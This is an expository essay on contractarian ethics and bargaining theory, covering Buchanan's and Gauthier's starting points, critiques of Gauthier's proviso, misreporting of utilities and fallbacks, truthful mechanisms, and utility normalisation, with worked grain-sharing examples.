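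Peter Vanderschraaf has argued that mutual advantage need not exclude the vulnerable, because those who cooperate can make supporting them a condition of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's model of trade shows how this could work. Two traders get 2 each if both keep their promises and 1 each if both break them. If only one breaks a promise, that trader gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that everyone must also pay an amount c each round to support people who cannot trade, and that nobody keeps promises to anyone who has ever failed to pay. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, people who comply expect 10 × (2 − c) in total. Those who refuse to pay may as well break their promise too, which earns them 3 in that round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 12. Complying is therefore in everyone's interest as long as c is no more than 0.8.

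The same mechanism could enforce almost any rule, including one that punishes people for helping outsiders. Mutual advantage is therefore compatible with protecting the vulnerable but does not require it. Whether they receive support depends on which convention the stronger members happen to adopt.

An impartial theory gives people without a threat advantage a claim, at least if it counts them among those who could reasonably reject its principles. Rawls's own theory makes this difficult because it describes justice as terms for people who cooperate over a complete life. Barry objected to keeping mutual advantage in a theory of impartiality. Future generations are one of the hardest cases, because people alive now can greatly harm those who will live in 200 years, who can do nothing in return.

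## Non-coercive starting points in contractarian ethics

Contractarians try to derive morality, or the authority of governments, from terms that self-interested people would accept. Unlike theorists in the impartial tradition that Barry describes, they do not assume that people already care about fairness, which makes it hard to choose a disagreement point. If people bargain from positions they won by force, the agreement rewards force, and Rawls's complaint about threat advantage applies. If the theorist removes the gains from force first, the theory may rely on moral norms it was supposed to derive, a difficulty discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. The economist James Buchanan let people bargain from what force had given them, while the philosopher David Gauthier removed those gains before the bargaining started.

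### Buchanan's natural distribution

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan mainly tries to explain how property rights could emerge among unequal, self-interested people. In the fourth chapter, available on Econlib as *Constitutional Contract*, two people share an island without law. Each divides their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other. Eventually, neither can do better by changing their own mix while the other's stays the same. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution, a term he takes from Winston Bush. Neither person has any rights in it, but each knows roughly what they will end up with, which gives them a starting point for bargaining.

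Suppose Clara and Dan, if left alone, could grow 60 and 20 sacks of grain a year respectively. In the natural distribution, Clara spends so much time on guard that she grows only 50, and Dan steals 20 of them. Dan spends so much time raiding that he grows only 10, so each ends up with 30.

Theft and defence waste 20 sacks a year, so both can gain from disarming. But Dan would refuse an agreement that each keeps what they grow, because he would get 20 sacks instead of 30. Clara has to give him something first, such as land that yields at least 10 sacks a year. She gains as long as she gives up less than 30 sacks a year. Buchanan concludes that self-interested people need not begin by recognising each other's right to what they produce. They may do so if both gain from it, partly because the rule is simple enough for everyone to settle on.

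If one party is much stronger, the contract may resemble slavery. The weak agree to work for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence, and both sides avoid the losses of fighting. Buchanan includes this case to keep the analysis general.

Each party would still like to break the agreement while the other keeps it. The prospect of retaliation may deter two people, but in a large group one person's theft hardly affects how others behave. Buchanan's parties therefore appoint an outside enforcer, whom he compares to a referee for two boys playing marbles. The referee enforces the rules but does not decide how many marbles each boy starts with.

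### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, wanted to show that rational people would keep a moral agreement voluntarily. He thought this possible only if they began from an acceptable initial bargaining position, meaning what each person brings to the bargain and keeps before they divide the gains from cooperation. He rejected both Buchanan's natural distribution and the threat point that John Harsanyi, following Nash, used. He argued that nobody's starting position should include anything gained by taking advantage of others.

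David Gauthier proposed a constraint called the Lockean proviso. John Locke held that people who take goods from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and Robert Nozick interpreted this as a ban on acquisitions that make others worse off. Gauthier extended the ban to all interaction but allowed people to worsen someone else's situation when necessary to avoid worsening their own.

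Applying the proviso takes two comparisons:

- I worsen your situation if you end up with less than you would have had in my absence.
- I better my own situation through interaction with you if I end up with more than I would have had in your absence.

Gauthier's proviso forbids people from bettering their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. Failing to help someone does not count as worsening their situation, because the other person's absence would not have helped them either. In one of Gauthier's examples, someone who lives upstream dumps waste in a river and kills fish that a neighbour downstream would have caught. The proviso permits this, although it harms the neighbour, because the polluter would have dumped the waste anyway and gains nothing from the neighbour's presence.

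Dan's raids violate the proviso because they give him 30 sacks instead of the 20 he would have without Clara, and leave Clara with 30 instead of 60. The proviso baseline is therefore (60, 20).

Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, traces how Gauthier derives property rights from the proviso. People have an exclusive right to their own bodies and abilities, because anyone else who used them would gain by interfering with their owner. They also have a right to compensation when others use the results of their labour. If Dan takes a tool that Clara made, and she loses 2 sacks while he gains 8, he owes her 2, even if she could have rented it out for 5. People may also claim land as their own if this leaves everyone at least as well off as common use did, for example because secure owners farm better and trade their surplus.

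These rights do not make people equal. Gauthier accepts that a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, provided he did not cause her poverty.

### Minimax relative concession

Once the baseline is fixed, Gauthier's bargainers divide the gains from cooperation. As *Morals by Agreement (Part 4)* (2010) explains, each party first claims the most it could possibly get, and then they look for the division that keeps the largest relative concession as small as possible. If m is a party's claim, x is what it receives and d is its initial bargaining position, its relative concession is

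(m − x) / (m − d).

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets its whole claim and 1 if it gains nothing from cooperating. Gauthier defends the rule of minimax relative concession by arguing that equally rational bargainers cannot expect others to make a larger relative concession than they would make themselves.

With two parties, the rule usually equalizes their relative concessions, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they divide grain that both value in the same way, each gets half the surplus, so only the baseline affects the result.

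Suppose Clara and Dan could produce 90 sacks a year by working together. The table shows the agreement for each baseline. In the threat baseline, Dan can burn Clara's harvest instead of stealing it, and Clara cannot retaliate. Burning it would leave her with nothing and him with only the 10 sacks he grew himself.

| Baseline | Clara and Dan start from | Surplus | Their claims | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
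| Threats | (0, 10) | 80 | (80, 90) | (40, 50) |
| Natural distribution | (30, 30) | 30 | (60, 60) | (45, 45) |
| Proviso | (60, 20) | 10 | (70, 30) | (65, 25) |

Each party's relative concession is one half in every row. From the proviso baseline, for example, Clara's is (70 − 65) / (70 − 60) and Dan's is (30 − 25) / (30 − 20). The rule treats the parties alike in every row, but Dan's share is twice as large with threats as under the proviso.

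### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier's main argument against coerced baselines is that people will not keep the agreements they lead to. In his example, forcing slaves to work burdens the masters and hurts the slaves. Both sides would gain if the masters gave up their chains and whips and the slaves went on serving them in return for somewhat better treatment. But once the masters give up the means of coercion, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving. Crawl Across the Ocean's *Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier's summary of the position of someone robbed and then offered a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

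Clara is in the same position. When they bargain from the natural distribution, she agrees to take 45 sacks because she would otherwise get 30. If Dan then gives up his weapons, she can leave and grow 60 alone. Dan can hold her to the agreement only by staying ready to raid, which takes effort the agreement was supposed to save. Under the proviso agreement, each gets 5 sacks more than they would have alone, so neither has a reason to leave once raiding is impossible.

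Gauthier also has to explain why Clara and Dan would not cheat while they cooperate. He argues that people do better by becoming constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with others who do the same. If people can read one another's character reasonably well, those who intend to cheat will find few partners. He adds that rational people should keep only roughly fair agreements, because someone who would keep any beneficial agreement invites others to offer bad terms.

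Buchanan's outside enforcer answers the argument from instability. The enforcer could hold Clara to the 45 sacks. If enforcement cost less than 30 sacks a year and the two parties split the cost equally, both would still be better off than in the natural distribution. The story therefore shows that coerced agreements are expensive to maintain, not that they must collapse. Gauthier accepts that they can last, but only with the help of ideology, entrenched historical advantages or unequal technology.

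### Whether the strong have reason to accept

The proviso agreement also has a stability problem, because it gives Dan 25 sacks and he can get 30 by raiding. It would give him more than raiding only if cooperation produced more than 100 sacks. If cooperation produced 120, bargaining from the proviso baseline would give (80, 40), and bargaining from the natural distribution would give (60, 60). Clara could refuse to cooperate for less than 80, and Dan might then prefer 40 to the 30 he gets by raiding. But Dan could equally refuse to cooperate for less than 60, and Clara would prefer 60 to 30.

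On the blog Hands and Cities, Joe Carlsmith objects that Gauthier needs a reason why both the strong and the weak should favour the proviso, and finds none in his appeals to impartiality. In Carlsmith's example, a strong man called Big beats a weaker man called Little until Little grows a garden for him. Little may do better by committing himself to refuse any deal based on the beatings, but Big can commit himself to refuse any other deal.

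Carlsmith is more sympathetic to Gauthier's exclusion of threats that hurt both sides. Before they know who will threaten whom, two parties may both prefer a world without such threats. This argument does not cover predation. Dan is better off raiding Clara than he would be if she did not exist, so he has no reason to want a world without raids unless he gets something in return.

When the strong gain too little from fair terms, Gauthier advises the weak to acquiesce, meaning to accept a worse deal without treating it as binding. He also concedes that his argument assumes equal rationality, which superior technology undermines by making some people better able to achieve their ends. The argument therefore fails in the cases where the weak most need protection.

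### Whether the proviso assumes what it should prove

Gauthier writes that rights are the starting point for agreement, not its outcome. Lehning finds this odd in a theory called morals by agreement. The proviso determines who owns what before anyone bargains, and much of the theory's content therefore does not come from a bargain. In the example, the proviso gives Clara 60 of her 65 sacks, and the bargaining adds 5.

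Gauthier has two replies. The first, the argument from stability, is that people who want willing partners have a practical reason to respect the proviso. The second is that the proviso is impartial. He argues that an ideal actor who knew she was a particular person with particular talents, but not which person, would not let anyone profit at another's expense, because she might be the victim. Lehning considers both replies circular.

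The second reply also shows how much Gauthier differs from Rawls, even though Rawls's contractors do not know who they are either. Rawls refuses to compare what people have in society with what they would have had outside it. Clara's 60 sacks may depend on seed, tools and knowledge she got from others, so it is unclear what she would grow alone. Gauthier thinks a person's natural talents should affect their share even when nobody knows whose talents are whose. He objects that Rawls's principle, which favours the worst off, lets the less talented take advantage of the more talented. Lehning replies that Rawls lets talented people earn more when this also benefits others, so both sides gain.

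Lehning also points out that Gauthier's bargainers have unequal talents but equal bargaining skill, because an ideally rational self represents each of them. This keeps the procedure fair, but Gauthier does not explain why differences in talent may affect the bargain when differences in bargaining skill may not.

Lehning suggests adding an earlier agreement about rights. But that agreement would need its own disagreement point. If that point were the natural distribution, Dan would demand something for giving up his raids, as in Buchanan's theory. If it were a more equal position, the theorist would have to justify the equality. Adding another bargain therefore moves the moral assumption to an earlier stage but does not remove it.

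### What counts as making someone worse off

Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, support the idea of a baseline without rights violations but argue that the proviso does not provide one. Their main objections are:

- **Proportion.** People may harm others to any extent to avoid the slightest loss to themselves.
- **Worse alternatives.** Suppose there are two slave owners, and the crueller one would own all the slaves if the other did not exist. The less cruel owner's slaves are then better off than they would be in his absence, so he does not violate the proviso.
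- **The meaning of absence.** If a parent's absence means that the parent never existed, the child would not exist either, so even serious abuse might not count as worsening the child's situation. If absence means being away for a moment, the winner of a fair contest may count as having taken advantage of the loser.
- **Rivalry.** Suppose that two people on separate islands each like to be better off than the other. A hard-working islander gains from having someone to outdo, and a lazy one loses from being outdone. The proviso then requires the hard-working islander to pay compensation, although Gauthier thinks that people who provide for themselves on separate islands owe each other nothing.

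The last objection affects bargaining because the lazy islander's baseline would include compensation for being outdone. Gauthier can avoid this by assuming that the parties take no interest in one another's welfare. Hubin and Lambeth reply that real people do care about their relative position, so terms based on that assumption may give them little reason to comply. The assumption can also protect people from exploitation, since Gauthier holds that a practice is exploitative if people accept its burdens only because of their feelings for others. Under this test, a wife's affection for her family could not justify the kind of unequal marriage that worried Sen.

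Acquisition is a further difficulty, because the proviso compares each step only with the one before. Suppose Clara and Dan each gather 20 sacks from common land. Clara then fences the land, doubles the total to 80 and pays Dan 20 to work for her. The proviso permits this because Dan is no worse off, and Clara keeps 60. If Dan had fenced the land first, he would have the 60. A baseline of 60 and 20 may therefore reflect who acted first, even when the two are equally talented and neither coerces the other. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar objection to Nozick.

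### People who cannot contribute

Carlsmith's harshest example involves Big and Little again. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so both get two if they cooperate. But Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. This clearly betters Big's situation by worsening Little's, but the proviso does not protect Little because it binds only people who intend to cooperate, and Big gains more from the burning than from cooperating. If Little had less to offer, Big would have reason to burn him for even a small gain.

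According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that contractarianism can include many disabled people and people who depend on care. Lawrence Becker argues that many disabled people could contribute if society made suitable accommodations, and that everyone could buy insurance against needing care. But people who know they are healthy would not agree to pay the same premium as people who know they are not. To get equal premiums, the theorist must assume that people don't know their own health, which makes the theory more like Rawls's. Anita Silvers and Leslie Pickering Francis argue that people who depend on care contribute by building trust, which makes cooperation easier for everyone.

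People could also refuse to cooperate with anyone who harms their pets, much as Vanderschraaf's cooperators support the vulnerable. But this protects an animal only if someone with enough bargaining power cares about it.

### Gauthier's revision and later work

Gauthier returned to the theory in "Twenty-Five On", his contribution to a 2013 symposium in *Ethics*. He no longer treated morality as the solution to a bargaining problem among people who each maximise their own utility. He now described rational cooperators as looking for an outcome that leaves no mutual gain unused. They are still self-interested, but they have a different view of what it is rational to do.

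His new rule is maximin proportionate gain. A party's cooperative minimum is its payoff when it gets none of the benefits of cooperation, and its cooperative maximum is its payoff when it gets all of them. Its proportionate gain is

(payoff − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

and the parties choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. If the minimum is the old initial bargaining position and the maximum is the old claim, this fraction is 1 minus the relative concession. The new rule then selects exactly the same outcomes as the old one, and Clara and Dan still get 65 and 25. The revision changes the reason for the rule. It still needs a baseline, because someone has to decide whether Dan's minimum is the 30 sacks he gets by raiding or the 20 he would grow alone.

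Gauthier also defended the use of an agreement that nobody ever made. He argued that following the terms people would have chosen together brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith replies that a pure egoist need not care about that ideal. It may be rational to accept a fortune for becoming disposed to tear out your hair whenever you hear a certain word, but this gives someone who never received the offer no reason to tear out their hair. A hypothetical agreement matters only if there is a reason to care about the situation in which people would have made it.

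Later writers disagree about how much a contractarian may assume. John Thrasher's argument that rationality does not require symmetry also applies to Gauthier's rule, while Johanna Thoma defended assumptions of this kind in 2015. Michael Moehler argued in 2020 that constrained maximisation puts morality into Gauthier's account of rational choice, so the theory is no longer contractarian in the traditional sense.

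## Misreported utilities, risk attitudes and fallbacks

In the story of Clara and Dan, everyone knows how much grain each could grow or steal. In practice, an arbitrator would usually have to ask them. A party that cannot threaten anyone can still get a larger share by misreporting its utilities or fallback.

### The cost of being cautious

Suppose two parties divide one unit of a good, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Party 2's utility equals its share, and party 1's is the square root of its share. Party 1 is therefore risk-averse: a quarter of the good for certain is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of all of it. If party 1 gets x, the Nash solution maximises √x × (1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

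(1 − x) / (2√x) = √x, so 1 − x = 2x and x = 1/3.

If party 1 instead reports that its utility equals its share, the Nash solution maximises x(1 − x), and party 1 gets 1/2. The lie raises its true utility from 0.58 to 0.71.

Party 1's caution reduces its share so much because it makes party 1 less willing to risk a breakdown for a larger share. A party with utility u and share x will accept at most a chance of about ε × u′(x)/u(x) of losing everything in return for a small extra share ε. At an equal split, party 2 would accept up to a 2% risk for another hundredth of the good, but party 1 would accept only 1%. When party 1 has a third, both would accept up to 1.5%. The Nash solution is the division at which these limits are equal.

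Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that making one party more risk-averse helps the other under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Their theorem requires that the agreements involve no risk, that both parties maximise expected utility, and that the first party becomes more cautious about every gamble.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, showed that a bargainer who is more cautious about most gambles, but not every gamble, can do better. Suppose party 1's utility were 2.5x for shares up to 4% and √x − 0.1 for larger ones. It would view gambles among the larger shares as before, but would be slightly less averse to risking ending up with nothing. It would then get 37%, and would still get more than a third if it became slightly more cautious about those larger shares. Rausser and Simon prove that for any bargainer there is another who is more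 cautious about all gambles except those that include very bad outcomes, and who does better against every opponent.

In Nash's model, attitudes to risk affect the division even though it involves no risk. The usual explanation is that the parties fear talks will fail, but Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that this relies on probabilities the model does not contain. They replaced expected utility with Menahem Yaari's theory, in which people value money linearly but may give less weight to uncertain gains. Two risk-averse parties then split the money equally, however cautious each of them is.

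The split also depends on why the parties are under pressure to settle. In an example from *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* (Dagan, Volij and Winter, 2001), both parties have Yaari preferences. Party 1 values a 50% chance of a dollar at 1/16 of a dollar, and party 2 values it at 1/4. Party 1 gets a third if they settle because talks might collapse, but half if they settle because they are impatient.

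Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) built the risk of failure into the model. Each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. In the simplest version, equally cautious parties split the good equally, and their talks fail half the time. A party with square-root utility would get 41% against a party with linear utility.

A cautious party can also recover some of its loss without lying, by bargaining in instalments. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* studies talks in which the parties divide part of the good in each round, and what they already hold becomes their fallback in the next. Dividing the good in two halves raises the cautious party's share from 33% to 39%. With many small instalments the share approaches one half, but the more risk-averse party never gets more than half.

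### When caution helps

Some agreements carry a risk of leaving a party worse off than no agreement. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can be an advantage in such cases, because a risk-averse party needs better terms to accept the risk.

Suppose two siblings inherit a house that each values at 100,000 dollars. Neither can buy the other out, so they can only agree on a lottery for it. If they don't agree, a court will sell the house cheaply and give each of them 25,000 dollars. If both value money linearly, this fallback is worth 0.25 to each on a scale where the house is worth 1, and the Nash solution gives each a 50% chance of the house. If sibling 1 instead has square-root utility, the certain 25,000 dollars is worth 0.5 to them on the same scale, and the Nash solution gives them a chance of (1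 + 0.5 − 0.25)/2, or 62.5%.

Sibling 1 therefore gains by pretending to be more cautious, which in this problem means overstating the value of its fallback. Reporting the fourth root of money as its utility would raise its chance of winning to 73%. With a slightly more extreme report, no lottery would seem acceptable to both siblings, and the house would go to the court.

The advantage of facing a more risk-averse opponent can also reverse when the agreement involves no risk. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a contest in which both sides demand the same large share and wait for the other to concede, without knowing how cautious the other is. When the two sides come from separate populations, people can do worse if their potential opponents become more risk-averse. Each side must concede just fast enough to keep the other willing to wait, which means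 conceding faster against a more cautious opponent. When the parties can also choose their opening demands, bold bargainers can gain by passing for cautious ones.

### Choosing which utilities to report

In a distortion game, the parties report utility functions, a bargaining rule picks an agreement from the reports, and each party judges the result by its true utility. For the one-good problem, party 1's share under the Nash solution depends on the two reports as follows:

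| | Party 2 reports linear utility | Party 2 reports square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 reports linear utility | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Party 1 reports square-root utility | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Party 1 does better with the linear report whatever party 2 reports, as Crawford and Varian (1979) established in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* for all reports that show no liking for risk. The slope of such a utility function never increases, so its slope at x is at most its average slope up to x, u(x)/x. Therefore u′(x)/u(x) is at most 1/x, its value for linear utility, and no other such report makes a party look as willing to risk a breakdown.

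Both parties therefore report linear utility, and each gets half. Party 1 benefits from being able to lie, but party 2 cannot gain by lying. The outcome is arguably fairer than the one under honest reporting, at least if one agrees with Volij and Winter that risk aversion should not reduce a party's share of a riskless division.

An arbitrator could refuse reports that show a liking for risk, but parties who negotiate without one have no reason to avoid them. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) allows such reports. Suppose party 2 claims that a share y gives it utility 1 − √(1 − y), while party 1 reports utility √(1 − y) from the remaining share. The reported utilities then always add up to 1, so the Nash solution gives each party a reported utility of 1/2, and party 1 gets a quarter of the good.

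Party 1 can no longer gain by reporting linear utility. If it did so, the feasible set would curve inwards, and in Gómez's game a coin toss would then decide who gets everything. Party 1 values that toss exactly as much as a guaranteed quarter share. Any share for party 1 between a quarter and a half can be an equilibrium, so the party that commits to its report first has the advantage.

With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no report is best regardless of what the other party reports. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that in some equilibria the parties end up as if each had started with half of every good and traded at market-clearing prices.

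This happens because a linear report works like a price list. Suppose party 2 reports that all the bread is worth 2 and all the wine is worth 1. Under the rules Sobel considers, which include those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, each party gets at least half of its reported maximum. Party 1 can therefore get only bundles that leave party 2 with at least 1.5, which are the bundles party 1 could buy at party 2's prices with a budget of 1.5. Attitudes to risk no longer matter, because what someone buys at given prices depends only on their preferences among bundles they would get for sure.

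*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) extended this result to any number of parties and to every bargaining rule that is efficient and individually rational. It assumes that everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Each party's budget is the market value of the goods it would keep if talks failed. The equilibrium outcomes therefore depend on the fallback but not on which of these rules is used.

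But in other equilibria the reports are not linear. Kıbrıs also gives an example of two parties who bargain over a public good under a rule whose outcome jumps as the reports change. By misreporting, they can reach an agreement that both would gain by changing.

Abandoning the disagreement point does not prevent manipulation either. Relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived from axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism*, scales each party's utilities from 0 to 1 and maximises their sum. With honest reports, it gives party 1 only a quarter of the good. Sobel (1998) showed in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* that the same equal-budget market outcomes are equilibria under this rule, and gave conditions under which they are the only equilibria without randomised reports.

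### False claims about the fallback

If two parties divide 100 dollars by giving each its claimed fallback plus half of whatever is left, a party that overstates its fallback by 20 dollars gets 10 dollars more, just as if the fallback had really improved. Both parties therefore want to claim more until their claims add up to 100. If the claims exceed 100, there appears to be nothing to gain from an agreement, and the talks fail. This is Nash's demand game, which has many equilibria, and the rule for dividing the surplus has no effect because the claims leave no surplus to divide.

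When the true fallbacks are private, some useful agreements fail. For example, a seller who doesn't sell a good keeps it, so the seller's fallback is the good's value to them. Suppose the buyer's and the seller's values are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 dollars. They name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both report their values honestly, this is the split-the-surplus rule.

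Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in 1983. A seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 25, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 8.33. A seller who values the good at 30 dollars asks for 45, and a buyer who values it at 50 offers 41.67, so they miss a gain of 20 dollars. They trade only when the gain is at least 25 dollars, which happens 28% of the time, although a gain exists 50% of the time. The missed sales are the ones with the smallest gains, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gains on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better in this case without an outside subsidy.

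Evidence helps with some claims about fallbacks. A worker can show a written job offer, and an employer can ignore claims without one. But a party that wants to look weak, for example to qualify for support, can hide its offers, and proving that no offer exists is much harder.

### Tougher delegates and changed preferences

A party can gain the same advantage without lying by sending someone else to bargain. Thomas Schelling discussed this use of agents in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the one-good problem, a cautious party 1 can send a delegate who cares only about the size of party 1's share and whose utility is linear in it. The delegate reports its preferences honestly and obtains half of the good.

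A delegate may also have a different fallback from the party it represents. Suppose that two parties are dividing 100 dollars, neither gets anything without a deal, and party 1's delegate gets satisfaction worth 20 dollars from walking out. The delegate will win 60 dollars. If both parties send delegates who would rather walk out than accept less than 60, the parties get nothing, although both would have accepted 50 themselves. A tough delegate helps only if the other side knows the delegate is tough and the principal cannot overrule the delegate.

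Rules that disregard threats do not solve this problem, because this delegate actually prefers to leave. The ROSE point, for example, also gives 60 dollars to party 1.

An arbitrator who can identify the principal could use the principal's preferences instead of the delegate's. This does not work if the party has changed its own preferences, for example by cultivating pride that makes an unequal deal painful. The arbitrator could use the party's preferences from before the talks, but would have to pick a date and would ignore changes that had nothing to do with bargaining.

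### Rules that reward honest reports

Under a truthful rule, no party can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. A simple example is random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one party to choose the outcome. A party's report matters only if that party is picked, and then it does best by reporting truthfully. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when people submit strict rankings of three or more options, a lottery over dictators is the only truthful rule that never picks an option if everyone prefers another.

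Nobody compromises under random dictatorship, which is why Bill and Jack both did worse with it than with Nash's swap. It can also leave a party below its fallback. Requiring the dictator to respect the others' fallbacks would prevent this, but it would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. For example, suppose two parties are dividing 100 dollars and have nothing to fall back on. If party 1 claims a fallback of 40 dollars, it gets either 100 or 40, an average of 70 instead of 50.

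In 2013, Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed a truthful rule that stays closer to the Nash solution. Their partial allocation mechanism divides goods among parties who would otherwise get nothing:

1. Find the Nash solution for the reported utilities.
2. For each party, find the Nash solution that the others would reach if that party were absent.
3. Let the party keep only a fraction of its share from step 1. The fraction is the product of the others' utilities in step 1 divided by the product of their utilities in step 2.

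The mechanism throws away the rest. A party's final utility is its utility from step 1 times this fraction. That final utility equals the full Nash product divided by a number the party cannot influence. The Nash solution maximises the product of the reported utilities, so a party does best by reporting its true utility.

The proof assumes that keeping half of a bundle gives half its utility, which is false for a party with square-root utility. The mechanism can instead let such a party keep its whole share with a probability equal to the fraction it would otherwise have kept. In the one-good problem, party 1 then keeps a third of the good with probability 2/3, which is worth 0.38. Reporting linear utility would get it half of the good with probability 1/2, which is worth only 0.35. Sending a delegate with linear utility would have the same result, so a truthful rule also removes the reason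 to send one.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel proved that every party keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its utility under the Nash solution. The loss is greatest when everyone wants the same thing. If n identical parties divide one good, each keeps ((n − 1)/n)^(n − 1) of its share, which is half for two parties and approaches 1/e as n grows. The next table compares the parties' utilities in the one-good problem with those in a problem with two goods, where party 1 places 90% of its value on bread and party 2 places 90% on wine:

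| Rule | One good | Bread and wine |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution, honest reports | 0.58 and 0.67 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Partial allocation | 0.38 and 0.38 | 0.81 and 0.81 |

Random dictatorship is better for both parties when they compete for a single good, because it wastes nothing. Partial allocation is much better when their tastes differ and there is more to gain from compromise.

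Getting parties to report their fallbacks honestly costs them more. Suppose party 1 has a real fallback of 20 dollars in the 100-dollar problem and gets it whenever the mechanism takes its share away. If it reports this fallback honestly, the Nash solution gives it 60 dollars, which it keeps with a probability of 40%, so it expects 36 dollars. If it claimed a fallback of either 0 or 40 dollars, it would expect 35. The mechanism rewards honesty, but party 1 expects to gain only 16 dollars over its fallback, and party 2 expects only 20 dollars, whereas each would gain 40 if both kept their full Nash shares.

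People may also lie when they have nothing to gain by it. In the experiment in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, participants kept shading their bids even when honest bids were strictly better for them whatever the other side did. The experimenters therefore tested whether presenting the information differently would lead to better choices.

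## How the baseline sets the scale of utilities

Even if every party reports honestly, an arbitrator still has to combine their utilities, and the zero and unit of each party's scale are arbitrary. Suppose option P gives two parties utilities of 2 and 9, and option Q gives them 4 and 5. The arbitrator could add the numbers or multiply them:

| Party 1's numbers | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Product for P | Product for Q |
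|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 11 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Tripled | 15 | 17 | 54 | 60 |
| Raised by 10 | 21 | 19 | 108 | 70 |

All three rows describe the same preferences. Tripling party 1's numbers changes which option has the larger sum, but it triples both products, so Q still has the larger one. Adding 10 to party 1's numbers raises both sums by 10 but changes which option has the larger product. Each party's utilities therefore need a fixed unit if the rule adds them and a fixed zero if it multiplies them.

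The same problem arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider someone who thinks average utilitarianism is much more likely to be true than total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism still determines almost every real choice about population if the two theories are scaled to count equally in a world with one person, because billions of people multiply its stakes. If they are instead scaled to count equally in a world with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines almost every choice, even for someone who thinks it unlikely.

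### The weights implied by a disagreement point

The Nash solution takes its zeros from the disagreement point d, and these zeros also determine a unit for each party. To see why, let x be the Nash solution and y any other feasible outcome. The parties could agree on a lottery that gives y with a tiny probability ε and x otherwise. This would change the product of their gains by a proportion of about

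ε × [(y1 − x1)/(x1 − d1) + (y2 − x2)/(x2 − d2)].

Since x already has the largest product, the bracket cannot be positive for any y. That means x also maximises the weighted sum w1u1 + w2u2, with weights

w1 = 1/(x1 − d1) and w2 = 1/(x2 − d2).

The more a party gains over its fallback, the less each unit of its utility counts. A threat lowers the target's fallback, which makes its gain larger and reduces its weight.

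On the frontier through the plans (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), these weights explain why the Nash solution stays at the corner (0.7, 0.7) until party 1's fallback passes 0.4. The weights are equal when d is (0, 0). Beyond the corner, party 2 loses 7/3 units for each unit that party 1 gains, so the agreement moves in party 1's favor only when party 1's relative weight exceeds 7/3. A threat that lowers party 2's fallback from 0 to about −0.93 changes the relative weight as much as raising party 1's fallback from 0 to 0.4.

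After that, the relative weight stays at 7/3 and every point on the line has the same weighted sum, so the weights no longer identify the agreement and only d does. In the 100-dollar problem the whole frontier is straight, so the weights are always equal and d only selects a point on the line.

Other rules imply weights too. Diffractor notes in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so an observer can infer each party's weight from the agreement.

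### Choosing a unit directly

An arbitrator could instead choose the units first and then maximise the sum. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) calls a method individual if each party's unit depends only on its own utilities, and collective if it may also depend on the others'. The Nash solution is collective because a party's weight depends on the agreement, which depends on every party's utilities.

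The simplest individual method is range normalisation, which gives each party's worst option a utility of 0 and its best option 1. Relative utilitarianism adds up these utilities. An extra 1% chance of getting a party's best option instead of its worst then counts the same for every party.

Dhillon and Mertens build on the argument that two options are not enough to compare strengths of preference. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and Ben prefers coffee to tea, we can tell who cares more only by asking how each compares tea and coffee with other things. Using those comparisons violates a condition in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining rankings, which requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's axioms, mainly by removing the part of this condition that makes the group ignore the strength of preferences, and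 prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms.

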